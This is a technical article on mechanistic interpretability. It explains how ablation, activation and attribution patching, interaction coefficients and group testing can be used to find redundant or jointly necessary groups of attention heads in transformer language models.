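# Finding Interacting Groups of Model Components with Group Testing, Compressed Sensing and Shapley Interaction Measures

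## Components, ablation and jointly necessary groups

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. A basic procedure is to disable a part, run the network again and measure what changes. This works well when parts contribute separately, but badly when they can stand in for one another. If two parts are redundant, disabling either one alone changes nothing, so an experimenter may conclude that neither matters, even though disabling both would destroy the behaviour. Finding such groups requires testing sets of parts, and a large network has far too many sets to test one by one. Researchers have therefore borrowed methods from older fields. Group testing finds a few defective items among many by testing them in pools. Compressed sensing recovers a long list of numbers from few measurements when most of the numbers are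 zero. Cooperative game theory provides methods, descended from the Shapley value, for dividing a coalition's output among its members and their combinations.

### What there is to switch off

The networks discussed here are mostly transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, using several attention heads in parallel. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) process each position separately with a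 large set of neurons. Elhage and colleagues show that an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' separate outputs. Heads are therefore convenient to remove, because an experimenter can replace one head's term in the sum and leave the layer's other heads unchanged.

Here a component is any part of a model that an experimenter can switch off or overwrite separately, usually a head, an MLP layer or a neuron. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys the alternatives to heads, including single neurons, whole layers and directions in activation space that involve many neurons.

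Components add their outputs to a common stream, but their effects on behaviour need not add up. Later layers read the sum through nonlinear operations, so the effect of one head's output can depend on what another head has written. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) points out that ablations made together at different places in the model compound through shared nonlinearities, in a way that separate ablations do not. Additivity is the assumption that the effect of ablating a set equals the sum of the effects of ablating each member separately. The architecture does not guarantee this, so whether it holds depends on the behaviour being studied.

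### Scores, ablations and the value function

To measure damage to a behaviour, we must first express the behaviour as a number. For example, in a prompt where John and Mary go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to somebody, the sensible next word is "Mary". The model assigns every possible next token a raw score, its logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It cancels the effect of components that raise both logits equally, and it is close to linear in the residual stream. Probabilities are not close to linear, because the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

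The choice between logit difference and probability can determine whether components appear to interact. Suppose two components each add 2 to a logit difference that would be −4 without them. Their effects add exactly on the logit scale. On the probability scale, either component alone raises the probability of "Mary" over "John" from about 2% to 12%, and the two together raise it to 50%. The joint gain is 48 points and the separate gains sum to only 20, but this apparent interaction is a product of the scale. Heimersheim and Nanda also note a weakness of the logit difference. If the model initially gives the wrong name the higher logit, any crude damage that flattens its output will look like an improvement.

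Ablation means replacing a component's output with a value that no longer carries the information of interest. The simplest replacement is zero, and another is the component's average output over many prompts. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites earlier work on interchange interventions for the objection that both replacements push the model too far from activations it could actually have.

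*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats an example in which the joint activity of two neurons always lies on a circle, so their mean activity is the centre of the circle, a state that no input produces.

The remaining option, activation patching, replaces the component's value with its value from another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda pair "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in". The swap affects components that process the landmark, but not those that only represent that this is an English sentence about a location. Activation patching therefore can't detect components that respond to both prompts in the same way. A head can matter under one replacement and not under another, so any claim about which heads a behaviour needs is relative to the replacement.

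Patching can be done in two directions. Noising puts values from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt to find which replacements break the behaviour. Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run to find which replacements restore it.

Once the prompts, the score and the replacement are fixed, every set S of components has a value v(S), which is the score when the components in S stay intact and all the others are ablated. The function v is called the value function, a term from cooperative game theory, where v(S) is what a coalition S of players can earn by itself. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) apply it to attention heads in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Within a range of three layers, they set the output of every head outside S to zero and let v(S) be the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history. Measuring v(S) for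 one set S is called a query, and it may take many forward passes because the score usually averages over many prompts.

### A helper, a primary and a backup

Consider three heads and a behaviour that needs the helper head H together with either the primary head P or the backup head B. Write h, p and b for the state of each head, 1 if intact and 0 if ablated. Then

v = hp + hb − hpb.

The last term stops the behaviour from counting twice when all three heads are intact. Eight queries exhaust the possibilities.

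| Left intact | Ablated | Score v |
|---|---|---|
| H, P, B | none | 1 |
| P, B | H | 0 |
| H, B | P | 1 |
| H, P | B | 1 |
| H | P, B | 0 |
| P | H, B | 0 |
| B | H, P | 0 |
| none | H, P, B | 0 |

Ablating one head at a time identifies only H, since ablating P or B alone leaves the score at 1. Starting with all three heads ablated and restoring just one identifies none of them, since the score stays at 0 whichever head is restored. Only ablating P and B together reveals that they matter. A jointly necessary group is a set whose removal destroys the behaviour, while removing any smaller part of it does not. {P, B} meets this definition, but {H, P} does not, because ablating H alone destroys the behaviour.

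The value function is the same for two cases that Mueller calls overdetermination and preemption. In overdetermination, P and B both act at once and either would suffice, like two rocks that hit a bottle together, an example Mueller takes from the philosophy of causation. In preemption, B does little until P is ablated and then takes over, so it is a backup in the strict sense. Preemption is easier to discover, because an experimenter can ablate the components already found and look for new ones that begin to matter. If P and B contribute equally and neither is detectable when ablated alone, there is no obvious place to begin.

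Such groups matter because a component that seems irrelevant when tested alone may be half of a redundant pair. In the example, an explanation based on single scores would include H but omit the heads that H helps. Removing only P would not suppress the behaviour. An engineer who pruned both P and B to save computation, because each scored zero, would destroy it. Butler and colleagues give some evidence that ignoring interactions does harm in practice. When they pruned heads from Llama, choosing heads by a method that accounted for interactions consistently preserved more test accuracy than choosing them with LASSO, a regression that here gives each head a single weight.

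Redundancy in real models is usually less complete than in this example. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup components compensated for about 0.7 of the lost effect. In the example, that would leave a score of 0.7 after P is removed, and the loss of 0.3 would understate P's role but not hide it. Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the contributions of several causes to one effect often simply add. Preemption had been documented, for example in the backup heads of a GPT-2 circuit. The example is also monotone, meaning that ablating more components never raises the score. Real models contain heads that lower the score, and ablating those raises it.

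### AND and OR change places

The phrase "jointly necessary" is ambiguous. Here it means that the behaviour fails when P and B are both ablated, though either one suffices if intact. It could also be read to mean that both must be intact. The relation is an OR among intact components and an AND among ablations. This is reversed for H and P in a model without B, where both must be intact and losing either makes the behaviour fail. By the definition used here, H and P are therefore two groups of one member each rather than one jointly necessary group.

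The same two relations appear in work on input words. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, contrast "take it easy", whose meaning requires all three words, with a review that calls a film boring and disappointing, where either adjective alone is enough to make the verdict negative. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) proves that an OR interaction becomes an AND interaction when the masked and unmasked states are swapped, and the same algebra applies to heads.

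It also explains why noising and denoising find different components. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that when two components are joined by AND, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. When they are joined by OR, noising only one has no effect, but denoising either one restores the behaviour. Running both tests is therefore sensible, and Mueller endorses it, but the H-P-B example shows that both can still miss components. P and B are joined by OR, but the behaviour also requires H, so switching on P or B alone restores nothing.

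Denoising can work somewhat better in practice than the table suggests, because a clean value pasted into a late head was computed with every earlier component intact. If H comes before P and affects the behaviour only through P, then P's clean value already includes H's contribution, and denoising P restores the behaviour. Denoising B would still fail if B writes little when P is intact.

### Counting from either end

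Interactions need a number as well as a name. The Möbius coefficient of a set S, which game theorists also call the Harsanyi dividend, is the part of v(S) that the smaller subsets of S do not account for. Inclusion-exclusion gives it:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S, including the empty set and S itself.

For a pair, this coefficient is v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅), where the baseline v(∅) is added back because subtracting the two separate values removes it twice. The order of an interaction is the number of components in S. The coefficients of all subsets of S sum to v(S), so the full list of coefficients contains the same information as the full table of queries. *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026) describes a game as additive when every coefficient above order one is zero.

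In the example, the coefficients are given by the formula hp + hb − hpb. {H, P} and {H, B} have coefficient 1, {H, P, B} has −1, and all others have 0. {P, B}, the group that single ablation missed, has coefficient 0 because this sum starts from the empty model, where P and B have no effect without H.

Now count from the intact model instead. Let h, p and b equal 1 when the head is ablated, and measure the damage, meaning the drop in score from its intact value of 1. The damage is

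h + pb − hpb.

| Set | Coefficient of the score, from the empty model | Coefficient of the damage, from the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| {H} | 0 | 1 |
| {P} | 0 | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 0 |
| {H, P} | 1 | 0 |
| {H, B} | 1 | 0 |
| {P, B} | 0 | 1 |
| {H, P, B} | −1 | −1 |

The behaviour is the same, but different pairs have non-zero coefficients. Signs can also flip, so two papers can report opposite signs for the same pair of heads even if their findings about the model agree. With H kept intact, the score for P and B is p + b − pb, which has a pair coefficient of −1, while the damage is pb, which has a pair coefficient of +1. Redundancy is therefore a negative interaction under the score convention and a positive one under the damage convention. Li and Zhang's coefficient for OR interactions follows the damage convention, as does, for sets of two or more, the cross-interaction that Vaidyanathan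 and colleagues define for patched heads. A positive cross-interaction for a pair means that each head's effect grows once the other is ablated.

The starting point also affects how many coefficients a description needs. If ten heads are fully redundant, so that any one of them sustains the behaviour, the damage from ablating heads in the full model has a single non-zero coefficient, of order ten. Describing the same behaviour by adding heads to the empty model takes 1,023 non-zero coefficients, one for every non-empty subset of the ten. A method that relies on sparsity, the assumption that only a few interactions are sizeable, may therefore succeed from one starting point and fail from the other.

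### The size of the search

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, for a total of 1,024. Testing every head alone takes 1,024 queries, every pair 523,776, and every triple 178,433,024. Assuming a tenth of a second per query, the single heads take under two minutes, the pairs about fourteen and a half hours, and the triples nearly seven months. There are about 45.5 billion groups of four, which would take about 144 years to test at the same rate. The number of possible sets of heads, of any size, has 309 digits.

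Scoring components individually does little to shorten the list of groups to test. In the example, P and B each score the same as an idle head, so an experimenter who tests combinations of only the promising heads will discard both before testing any pairs. Any method that needs fewer tests has to assume something about the value function. *Learning to Understand* (2024) names the most common assumption, which is that only a few of the 2ⁿ Möbius coefficients of a function of n inputs are non-zero and that those few are of low order. Recovering the coefficients is then tractable.

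## What activation patching and attribution patching measure, and what they miss

Researchers usually avoid searching over sets of components by scoring components one at a time. Activation patching measures each score with a separate run of the model, while attribution patching estimates all the scores together from a gradient. Between 2024 and 2026, several papers made these estimates considerably more accurate, but even accurate scores for individual components don't measure the combined effect of two components.

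### Formulas and costs

Take a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt and a score such as the logit difference. Let aᵢ be the activation of component i on the clean prompt, aᵢ′ its activation on the corrupted prompt, and δᵢ = aᵢ′ − aᵢ the change. Activation patching, in the noising direction, measures the damage

D(i) = score of the clean run − score of the clean run with aᵢ′ in place of aᵢ.

The model recomputes every layer after the patch, so D(i) includes the component's indirect effects through later components. D(i) is exact for one component, one prompt pair and one kind of replacement. Each prompt pair takes one forward pass per component, plus two to collect the activations. The 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B and 100 prompt pairs require 102,400 patched runs. Smaller components require far more runs because there are more of them. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion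 neurons in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, treating each neuron at each token position as a separate component.

Attribution patching replaces the patched run with a first-order Taylor estimate:

D̂(i) = δᵢ · ∇ᵢD,

where ∇ᵢD is the gradient of the damage with respect to component i's activation, taken at the clean run. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every component at once. The same 100 prompt pairs therefore need 200 forward and 100 backward passes, however many components the model has.

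Kramár and colleagues suggest ranking the components by the estimate, then running activation patching on them in that order to remove false positives. This can still miss a component that the estimate wrongly places near the bottom. Even a perfect estimate doesn't help with a redundant pair. In the earlier example of a helper H, a primary P and a backup B, it would correctly score P at zero.

### Noising, denoising and the difference between them

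Vaidyanathan and colleagues work out exactly what separates a component's noising score from its denoising score. Every component in a transformer has a bypass. The residual stream carries information past it to later layers, and a head also has the other heads of its layer beside it. The component and its bypass can each carry clean or corrupted values, which makes four possible runs. Write Y(r, m) for the score, with r for the bypass and m for the component, and 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Then

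- noising measures Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)
- denoising measures Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)
- the interaction is INT = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0).

The noising effect therefore equals the denoising effect plus INT. The terms for these quantities come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect among the routes it takes. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect, the part that flows through the component while the bypass stays corrupted. Noising measures the natural indirect effect, which also includes the interaction.

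"Pure" is a technical term here and doesn't mean that denoising is the better measurement. Either effect can be written in terms of the other, since the denoising effect equals the noising effect minus the interaction. Noising measures what the component contributes when everything else works, and denoising measures what it contributes when nothing else does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the size and sign of the interaction as information about the component, and they do not recommend removing the interaction.

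They also prove what controls its size. Let δₘ and δᵣ be the changes in the component's output and in its bypass between the two prompts. Let Q be the Hessian of the score (its matrix of second derivatives) with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. Then

INT = δₘᵀ Q δᵣ, and |INT| ≤ ‖δₘ‖ · ‖δᵣ‖ · (the largest curvature in the parallelogram).

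The proof moves the component a fraction s of the way between its two values, and the bypass a fraction t. INT is a difference between two differences, so applying the fundamental theorem of calculus once in s and once in t turns it into an integral of the mixed second derivative. The interaction disappears if either the component or the bypass does not change between the prompts, or if the later layers respond to the two changes additively, as they do wherever they are close to linear. When the researchers gradually moved six GPT-2 heads from their clean to their corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

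This suggests noising and denoising should agree when the two prompts are nearly the same, and they do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of several models by each method, using exact activation patching throughout, and computed the Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings (1 means identical order). Their tasks included indirect object identification (completing the prompt about John and Mary) and Greater-Than, in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

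| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed in number | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than, first year's ending set to 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, all names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, all names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
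| Greater-Than, first year's ending set to 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The lowest values may overstate the disagreement, because a rank correlation over all heads gives equal weight to the many heads that do almost nothing, and their order is close to arbitrary. A value of 0.10 could occur even with fair agreement about the few heads that matter. In GPT-2 small, however, the top heads differ too, and the head that ranks first under denoising ranks twelfth under noising. Near-identical prompts are an imperfect remedy, since patching misses any component that responds the same way to both.

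A small INT does not rule out a redundant partner either. INT compares a component's effect in only two settings, one where all other components are clean and one where they are all corrupted. In the H-P-B example, P has no effect in either setting, so noising, denoising and INT are all zero for P. P has an effect only when H is intact and B is ablated, and no single-component patch in either direction creates that state.

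### From single effects to the effect of a set

Vaidyanathan and colleagues extend the analysis to patching several components together. For a set S,

D(S) = Σ D(i) over the members i of S + Σ xINT(T) over all subsets T of S with two or more members.

Here xINT(T) is the cross-interaction of T, the Möbius coefficient of the damage measured from the intact model. For a pair, it is D({i, j}) − D(i) − D(j). The theorem is an identity that holds for any model and any score, so it is no reason to expect the higher-order terms to be small. A set of 26 heads has 26 single effects and 67,108,837 cross-interactions. If we predict the joint damage from the single scores alone, we assume that the cross-interactions sum to about zero.

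Researchers routinely make this assumption when they judge a circuit, a group of components that supposedly carries out a behaviour. They usually test its faithfulness, meaning how much of the behaviour survives when they ablate everything outside the circuit. This measures the joint effect of ablating a very large set of components, including their interactions, but researchers often choose the circuit's components by scoring each one individually.

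In the Greater-Than task, for example, the score is the average logit of the year endings above the first year's, minus the average logit of the others. The researchers ablated GPT-2 small's MLP layers, numbered from 0, by replacing each layer's output with its mean over prompts in which the first year ends in 01. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which exceeds the sum of the separate drops, 0.891, by 0.216. This positive cross-interaction indicates that each layer partly compensates when the other is ablated, so single scores understate how much the two matter as a pair.

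MLP 0 and MLP 1 have a cross-interaction of −0.286. Ablating MLP 0 alone does some of its damage by corrupting the input to MLP 1. If MLP 1's output is also fixed, the corrupted input can't change it, so ablating both does less damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. One expects a negative cross-interaction when components work in a chain.

### Where the gradient goes wrong

Attribution patching also introduces its own errors. Kramár and colleagues identify two situations in which it scores a component far too low.

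The first is saturated attention. A head computes how much to attend to each token by comparing a query vector with key vectors and passing the results through a softmax, which converts them into weights that sum to 1. If only one key changes, its token's weight follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Suppose the clean input to the curve is 6, which gives an attention weight of 0.998, and the patch lowers the input by 8. The weight falls to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a drop of 0.02, which is too small by a factor of more than 40.

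The remedy, the QK fix, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. For a query, the estimate is the change in the attention weights multiplied by the gradient with respect to those weights. A key affects the weights of many queries, so its estimate sums over those queries. The naive computation for keys grows with the cube of the prompt length, but Kramár and colleagues found a version that grows with the square. The fix takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

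Attribution patching can also be inaccurate when a component's effects cancel, because a small error in one effect can be large relative to their sum. For example, a component's direct effect on the output may be +1.00 and its indirect effect through later layers −0.90, for a total of +0.10. If the gradient gives −0.99 for the indirect effect, an error of 10%, the estimated total is +0.01, a tenth of the true value.

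Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer breaks any cancellation that runs through it. GradDrop takes L extra backward passes for a model with L layers, or about half as many if the implementation reuses intermediate results. AtP\* combines attribution patching with both fixes.

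In tests on Pythia-12B with a single pair of prompts about cities and countries, the QK fix removed most of the serious misses among attention components, and GradDrop corrected the largest misses among neurons. GradDrop helped less over many prompts, because cancellation depends on the prompt and tends to average out. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend full AtP\* for single prompt pairs, the QK fix alone for attention over many prompts, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many prompts.

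Kramár and colleagues note that activation patching gives little weight to a component when later components compensate for its loss, and that GradDrop may partly offset this. One of GradDrop's terms blocks the compensating layer, so a primary head with backups could receive a respectable estimate. But the head will fail if activation patching is then used to verify the estimate, because patching it alone has only a small effect.

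### Better estimates of single effects

Early evidence on the accuracy of attribution patching was discouraging. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the method to edges, the connections that carry one component's output into a later component, and called this edge attribution patching (EAP). On a small model that completes Python docstrings, EAP's scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the effects measured by activation patching (R² = 0.27). They took the fitted slope of 0.531 as a sign that EAP overstated effects about twofold. When they moved an outlying edge gradually towards its corrupted value, its effect changed steeply at first and then levelled off, but EAP extrapolates from the initial gradient.

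Even so, EAP was better than ACDC, an algorithm that uses activation patching to prune edges, at recovering manually identified circuits on two of three tasks. Rough estimates can evidently produce a useful ranking, although the comparison is limited because the manual circuits were themselves imperfect, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that EAP fails when the score is the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched output distribution is from the original. The divergence has its minimum of zero at the clean run, so the gradient there is zero and every estimate is zero too.

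**Integrated gradients** corrects for a curve that bends by averaging the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted values. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) stresses that the two ways of doing this measure different things. Moving one head at a time, with everything else clean, converges on that head's exact patching effect. With ten steps and the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, this takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which Zhang and Wang put at about 25 GPU-days per task. Activation patching would measure the same effects exactly in 1,024 forward passes, so the one-head-at-a-time method is useful for checking other approximations but not as a practical tool.

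EAP-IG, the version in common use, moves all the activations together, so the compute it needs depends on the number of steps and not on the number of components. Moving them together also means that each score includes some of the component's interactions with the others, which can be useful. Suppose that in the H-P-B example the damage varies smoothly as h + pb − hpb, where each letter runs from 0 (intact) to 1 (ablated). Moving all three from 0 to 1 together and averaging the gradients gives H a score of 2/3 and P and B 1/6 each. P and B no longer score zero, because the path passes through states in which both are partly ablated. But their scores don't show that the two heads interact with each other, since a weak component that works alone could also score 1/6.

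*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) describes relevance patching, which keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. During the backward pass, its rules treat several quantities as constants, including the scaling factor in layer normalisation and the attention weights. Like attribution patching, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass. On 100 prompt pairs for indirect object identification, its correlation with activation patching for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching.

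The gains for attention outputs were smaller. This may be partly because the attention rule gives a component no credit for changing where later heads attend, whereas the QK fix is designed to estimate that effect more accurately. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that choosing the rules more carefully could help.

**Second-order correction.** Zhang and Wang go one term further in the Taylor series. Let Cᵢᵢ be the Hessian of the damage with respect to component i's activation. Then

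D(i) = δᵢ · ∇ᵢD + ½ δᵢᵀ Cᵢᵢ δᵢ + remainder.

If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most L₃ along the path from clean to corrupted, the remainder is at most L₃‖δᵢ‖³/6. Differentiating the product of the gradient and δᵢ gives the Hessian-vector product Cᵢᵢδᵢ without writing out the full Hessian, and takes about three times the compute of one backward pass. For large changes, applying the correction in K equal steps reduces the error bound by a factor of K².

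The size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate, |δᵢᵀCᵢᵢδᵢ| / (2|D̂(i)|), serves as a reliability score. Zhang and Wang prove that the relative error of attribution patching is within a fraction α of this score, where α is the ratio of the largest possible remainder to the second-order term. A score near 1 means that the curvature attribution patching ignores may be as large as its estimate. The bound on the remainder depends on L₃, which in practice has to be estimated by sampling the path. With these sampled values, the bound held for 82% of component-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia-410M, flagging components with a score threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

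Their main accuracy measure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
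| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The five-step correction works well on indirect objects, except on Pythia-410M, where a single step overshoots so far that it doubles the error. The correction barely helps on factual recall. More steps should bring the error towards zero, so the 57% that remains on Gemma-2-9B suggests that five steps are far too few for these prompts, or that something besides step size makes the estimates differ from the measurements.

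There may be such a difference. Zhang and Wang's appendix describes computing one Hessian-vector product for all components together and then projecting it onto each. With Cᵢⱼ for the block of second derivatives that links components i and j, the projection for component i is

δᵢᵀ Cᵢᵢ δᵢ + Σ δᵢᵀ Cᵢⱼ δⱼ, summed over all j other than i.

This is the component's own curvature plus its couplings with every other component, but the formula for a single patch includes only the component's own curvature. Computing that curvature separately for each component would take one product per component, and each product takes more compute than the forward pass that would measure the effect exactly. The method therefore saves compute only by including the interactions in each component's estimate.

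Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measure a small sample of components exactly and shift all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. This helps because many components' errors have the same sign on a single prompt. On Gemma-2-9B neurons, the method lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates, and the gains also held on a model with 32 billion parameters. For effects averaged over many factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error by 75% to 79%. They warn that low error on single effects does not imply that a circuit patched as a whole will be faithful.

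### Could second derivatives find the pairs?

The couplings that contaminate a single-component estimate are the quantities to measure when searching for redundant pairs. Measuring them all takes one Hessian-vector product per component, fewer than Zhang and Wang assumed when they set the couplings aside. They put the number of products as proportional to n², the square of the number of components. But the product computed with only component i shifted contains Cⱼᵢδᵢ for every other component j, and the dot product of that term with δⱼ, which takes almost no compute, gives the coupling of i with j. For 1,024 heads, this method takes 1,024 products per prompt pair, while patching every pair directly takes 523,776 runs. It also computes each coupling twice, once from each component, which provides a check on the arithmetic.

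These couplings, however, describe a different intervention from joint activation patching. Zhang and colleagues define theirs by adding a shift to each component and letting the model recompute the later layers, whereas joint patching overwrites each component's activation. The two interventions are equivalent for one component or for two heads in the same layer, but they differ when one component feeds another.

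Suppose a later component copies an earlier one, the corrupted prompt changes each by 1, and the damage is the sum of their changes. Patching the earlier component alone does damage of 2, because the copy changes too. Patching the later one alone does damage of 1. Adding a shift to both does damage of 3, because the later component gets its own shift as well as the change passed on from the earlier one. That equals the sum of the separate damages, so the coupling is zero. Overwriting both does damage of 2, so the cross-interaction is −1. The example is linear, so every second derivative is zero even though overwriting produces a cross-interaction. The negative value for MLP 0 and MLP 1 in the Greater-Than task is the kind of effect that the Hessian would miss.

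The mismatch can be partly corrected. Overwriting the later component is equivalent to shifting it by δⱼ minus the change that patching i has already caused in it. Running the model once with i patched gives that change for every later component, so the correction adds one forward pass per component. Zhang and Wang estimate only isolated effects, as does Zhang and colleagues' later Guided-AP method, so neither provides evidence on how well the corrected coupling would predict measured joint damage.

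Second derivatives would describe only what happens close to the clean run. They may be small there if a backup stays inactive until the primary's output is almost gone. Interactions in larger groups are even harder to detect. If three heads are fully redundant and the damage is the product of their three ablation states, all first and second derivatives are zero at the clean run, and even exact patching of any one or two of the heads would show no damage.

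## What group testing theory proves about finding hidden groups

Ablating all three heads of a fully redundant group destroys the behaviour, and so does ablating any larger set that includes them. In group testing, the experimenter therefore ablates many heads at once, checks whether the behaviour survives, and then narrows down which heads were responsible. Mathematicians have worked out how many queries such searches need, but their results assume that networks behave more simply than they do.

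### Pooled tests and the information bound

During the Second World War, the United States tested every man called up for military service for syphilis. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed mixing blood from several men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears the whole pool, and after a positive result the laboratory tests its members individually. If a fraction p of the men are infected, pools of n men need on average

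1/n + 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

tests per man. At an infection rate of 1%, the best pool size is 11 and the army needs only about 20% as many tests. At 15% the saving falls to 28%, and at 30% it is 1%. Dorfman named two conditions for the method to pay off: the defect must be rare, and testing a pool must be easier than testing its members separately. Ablation meets the second condition very well, because a query takes the same computation whether it ablates one head or 500.

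Suppose that five of a model's 1,024 heads are critical, meaning that ablating any one of them destroys the behaviour, and that the other heads have no effect on it. Call a query positive if it destroys the behaviour, which happens exactly when it ablates at least one critical head. This is Dorfman's problem with heads in place of soldiers. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) gives the worst case of Dorfman's scheme as 2√(Nd) tests for N items of which d are defective, or about 143 tests here.

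Binary splitting needs fewer queries. The experimenter ablates all the heads and, if the result is positive, ablates half of them. If that result is also positive, the search continues in that half; otherwise the other half must contain a critical head, so the search moves there without a further check. Ten halvings reduce 1,024 heads to one. The experimenter then leaves that head intact and repeats the search on the rest. Finding all five heads takes at most 56 queries, including one at the end to confirm that none remain. Dividing the heads into five equal blocks beforehand and searching each block lowers the maximum to 50.

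No method can do much better, because T yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2ᵀ possibilities and there are C(N, d) ways to choose d heads from N. Certainty therefore requires at least log₂ C(N, d) queries. For five heads among 1,024, this information bound is 43.08, so at least 44 queries are needed. If the search is allowed to fail and all sets of d heads are equally likely, T queries succeed with probability at most 2ᵀ/C(N, d). In the same example, 40 queries succeed at most 12% of the time.

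Group testing loses its advantage if critical heads are common. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that no adaptive method beats testing every item individually when at least 36.9% of the items are defective, which would be 378 of the 1,024 heads.

### Choosing the queries in advance

Binary splitting is adaptive, since each query depends on earlier answers. In a fixed design, the experimenter chooses all the queries beforehand and can run them in parallel. If the design must work for every possible set of critical heads, then for each such set, every harmless head must appear in at least one query that contains none of the critical heads. This requirement makes the number of queries grow roughly as d² instead of d. For five critical heads among 1,024, the standard guarantee for a random design requires about 600 queries, compared with 50 for the adaptive search.

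Much of this difference comes from requiring certainty. If a small probability of error is acceptable, fixed designs need asymptotically no more queries than the information bound, as long as d grows no faster than N to the power 0.409. For N = 1,024 that power is about 17, though a result about large N is only a rough guide at this size. An experimenter with a language model seldom needs a fixed design, because fifty queries run one after another take only five seconds at a tenth of a second each.

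### Tests that detect only whole groups

Now suppose that no single head is critical, but ablating both P and B destroys the behaviour. Binary splitting fails in this case. Ablating all the heads gives a positive result, but about half the time the first split puts P and B in different halves. Ablating one half then does not destroy the behaviour, so the algorithm wrongly treats the other half as containing a critical head. It keeps dividing that half, gets a negative result each time, and ends up reporting an arbitrary head. Hierarchical patching, which tests whole blocks of a model and subdivides only the blocks that matter, has the same weakness.

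The right model for redundancy is one in which a query is positive if it contains every member of at least one hidden group. Torney first generalised group testing in this way in 1999, according to *Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries* (Austhof, Reyzin and Tani, 2025). Angluin and Chen (2006) motivate the problem with chemistry in *Learning a Hidden Hypergraph*. An experimenter who mixes many chemicals in one test tube sees a reaction if the tube contains at least one complete reacting set. A hypergraph is a network whose edges can join any number of points, so a reacting set of three chemicals is an edge that joins three points.

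| Ablation | Group testing | Hypergraph learning | Boolean logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| component | item | vertex | variable |
| jointly necessary group | positive complex | edge | term |
| query on a set | test on a pool | edge-detecting query | membership query |

The H-P-B example can be written in Boolean logic as "H or (P and B)", or in arithmetic as its damage formula, h + pb − hpb. The Boolean version is a monotone DNF (disjunctive normal form), which is an OR of ANDs with no negations.

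### Finding one hidden pair in 20 queries

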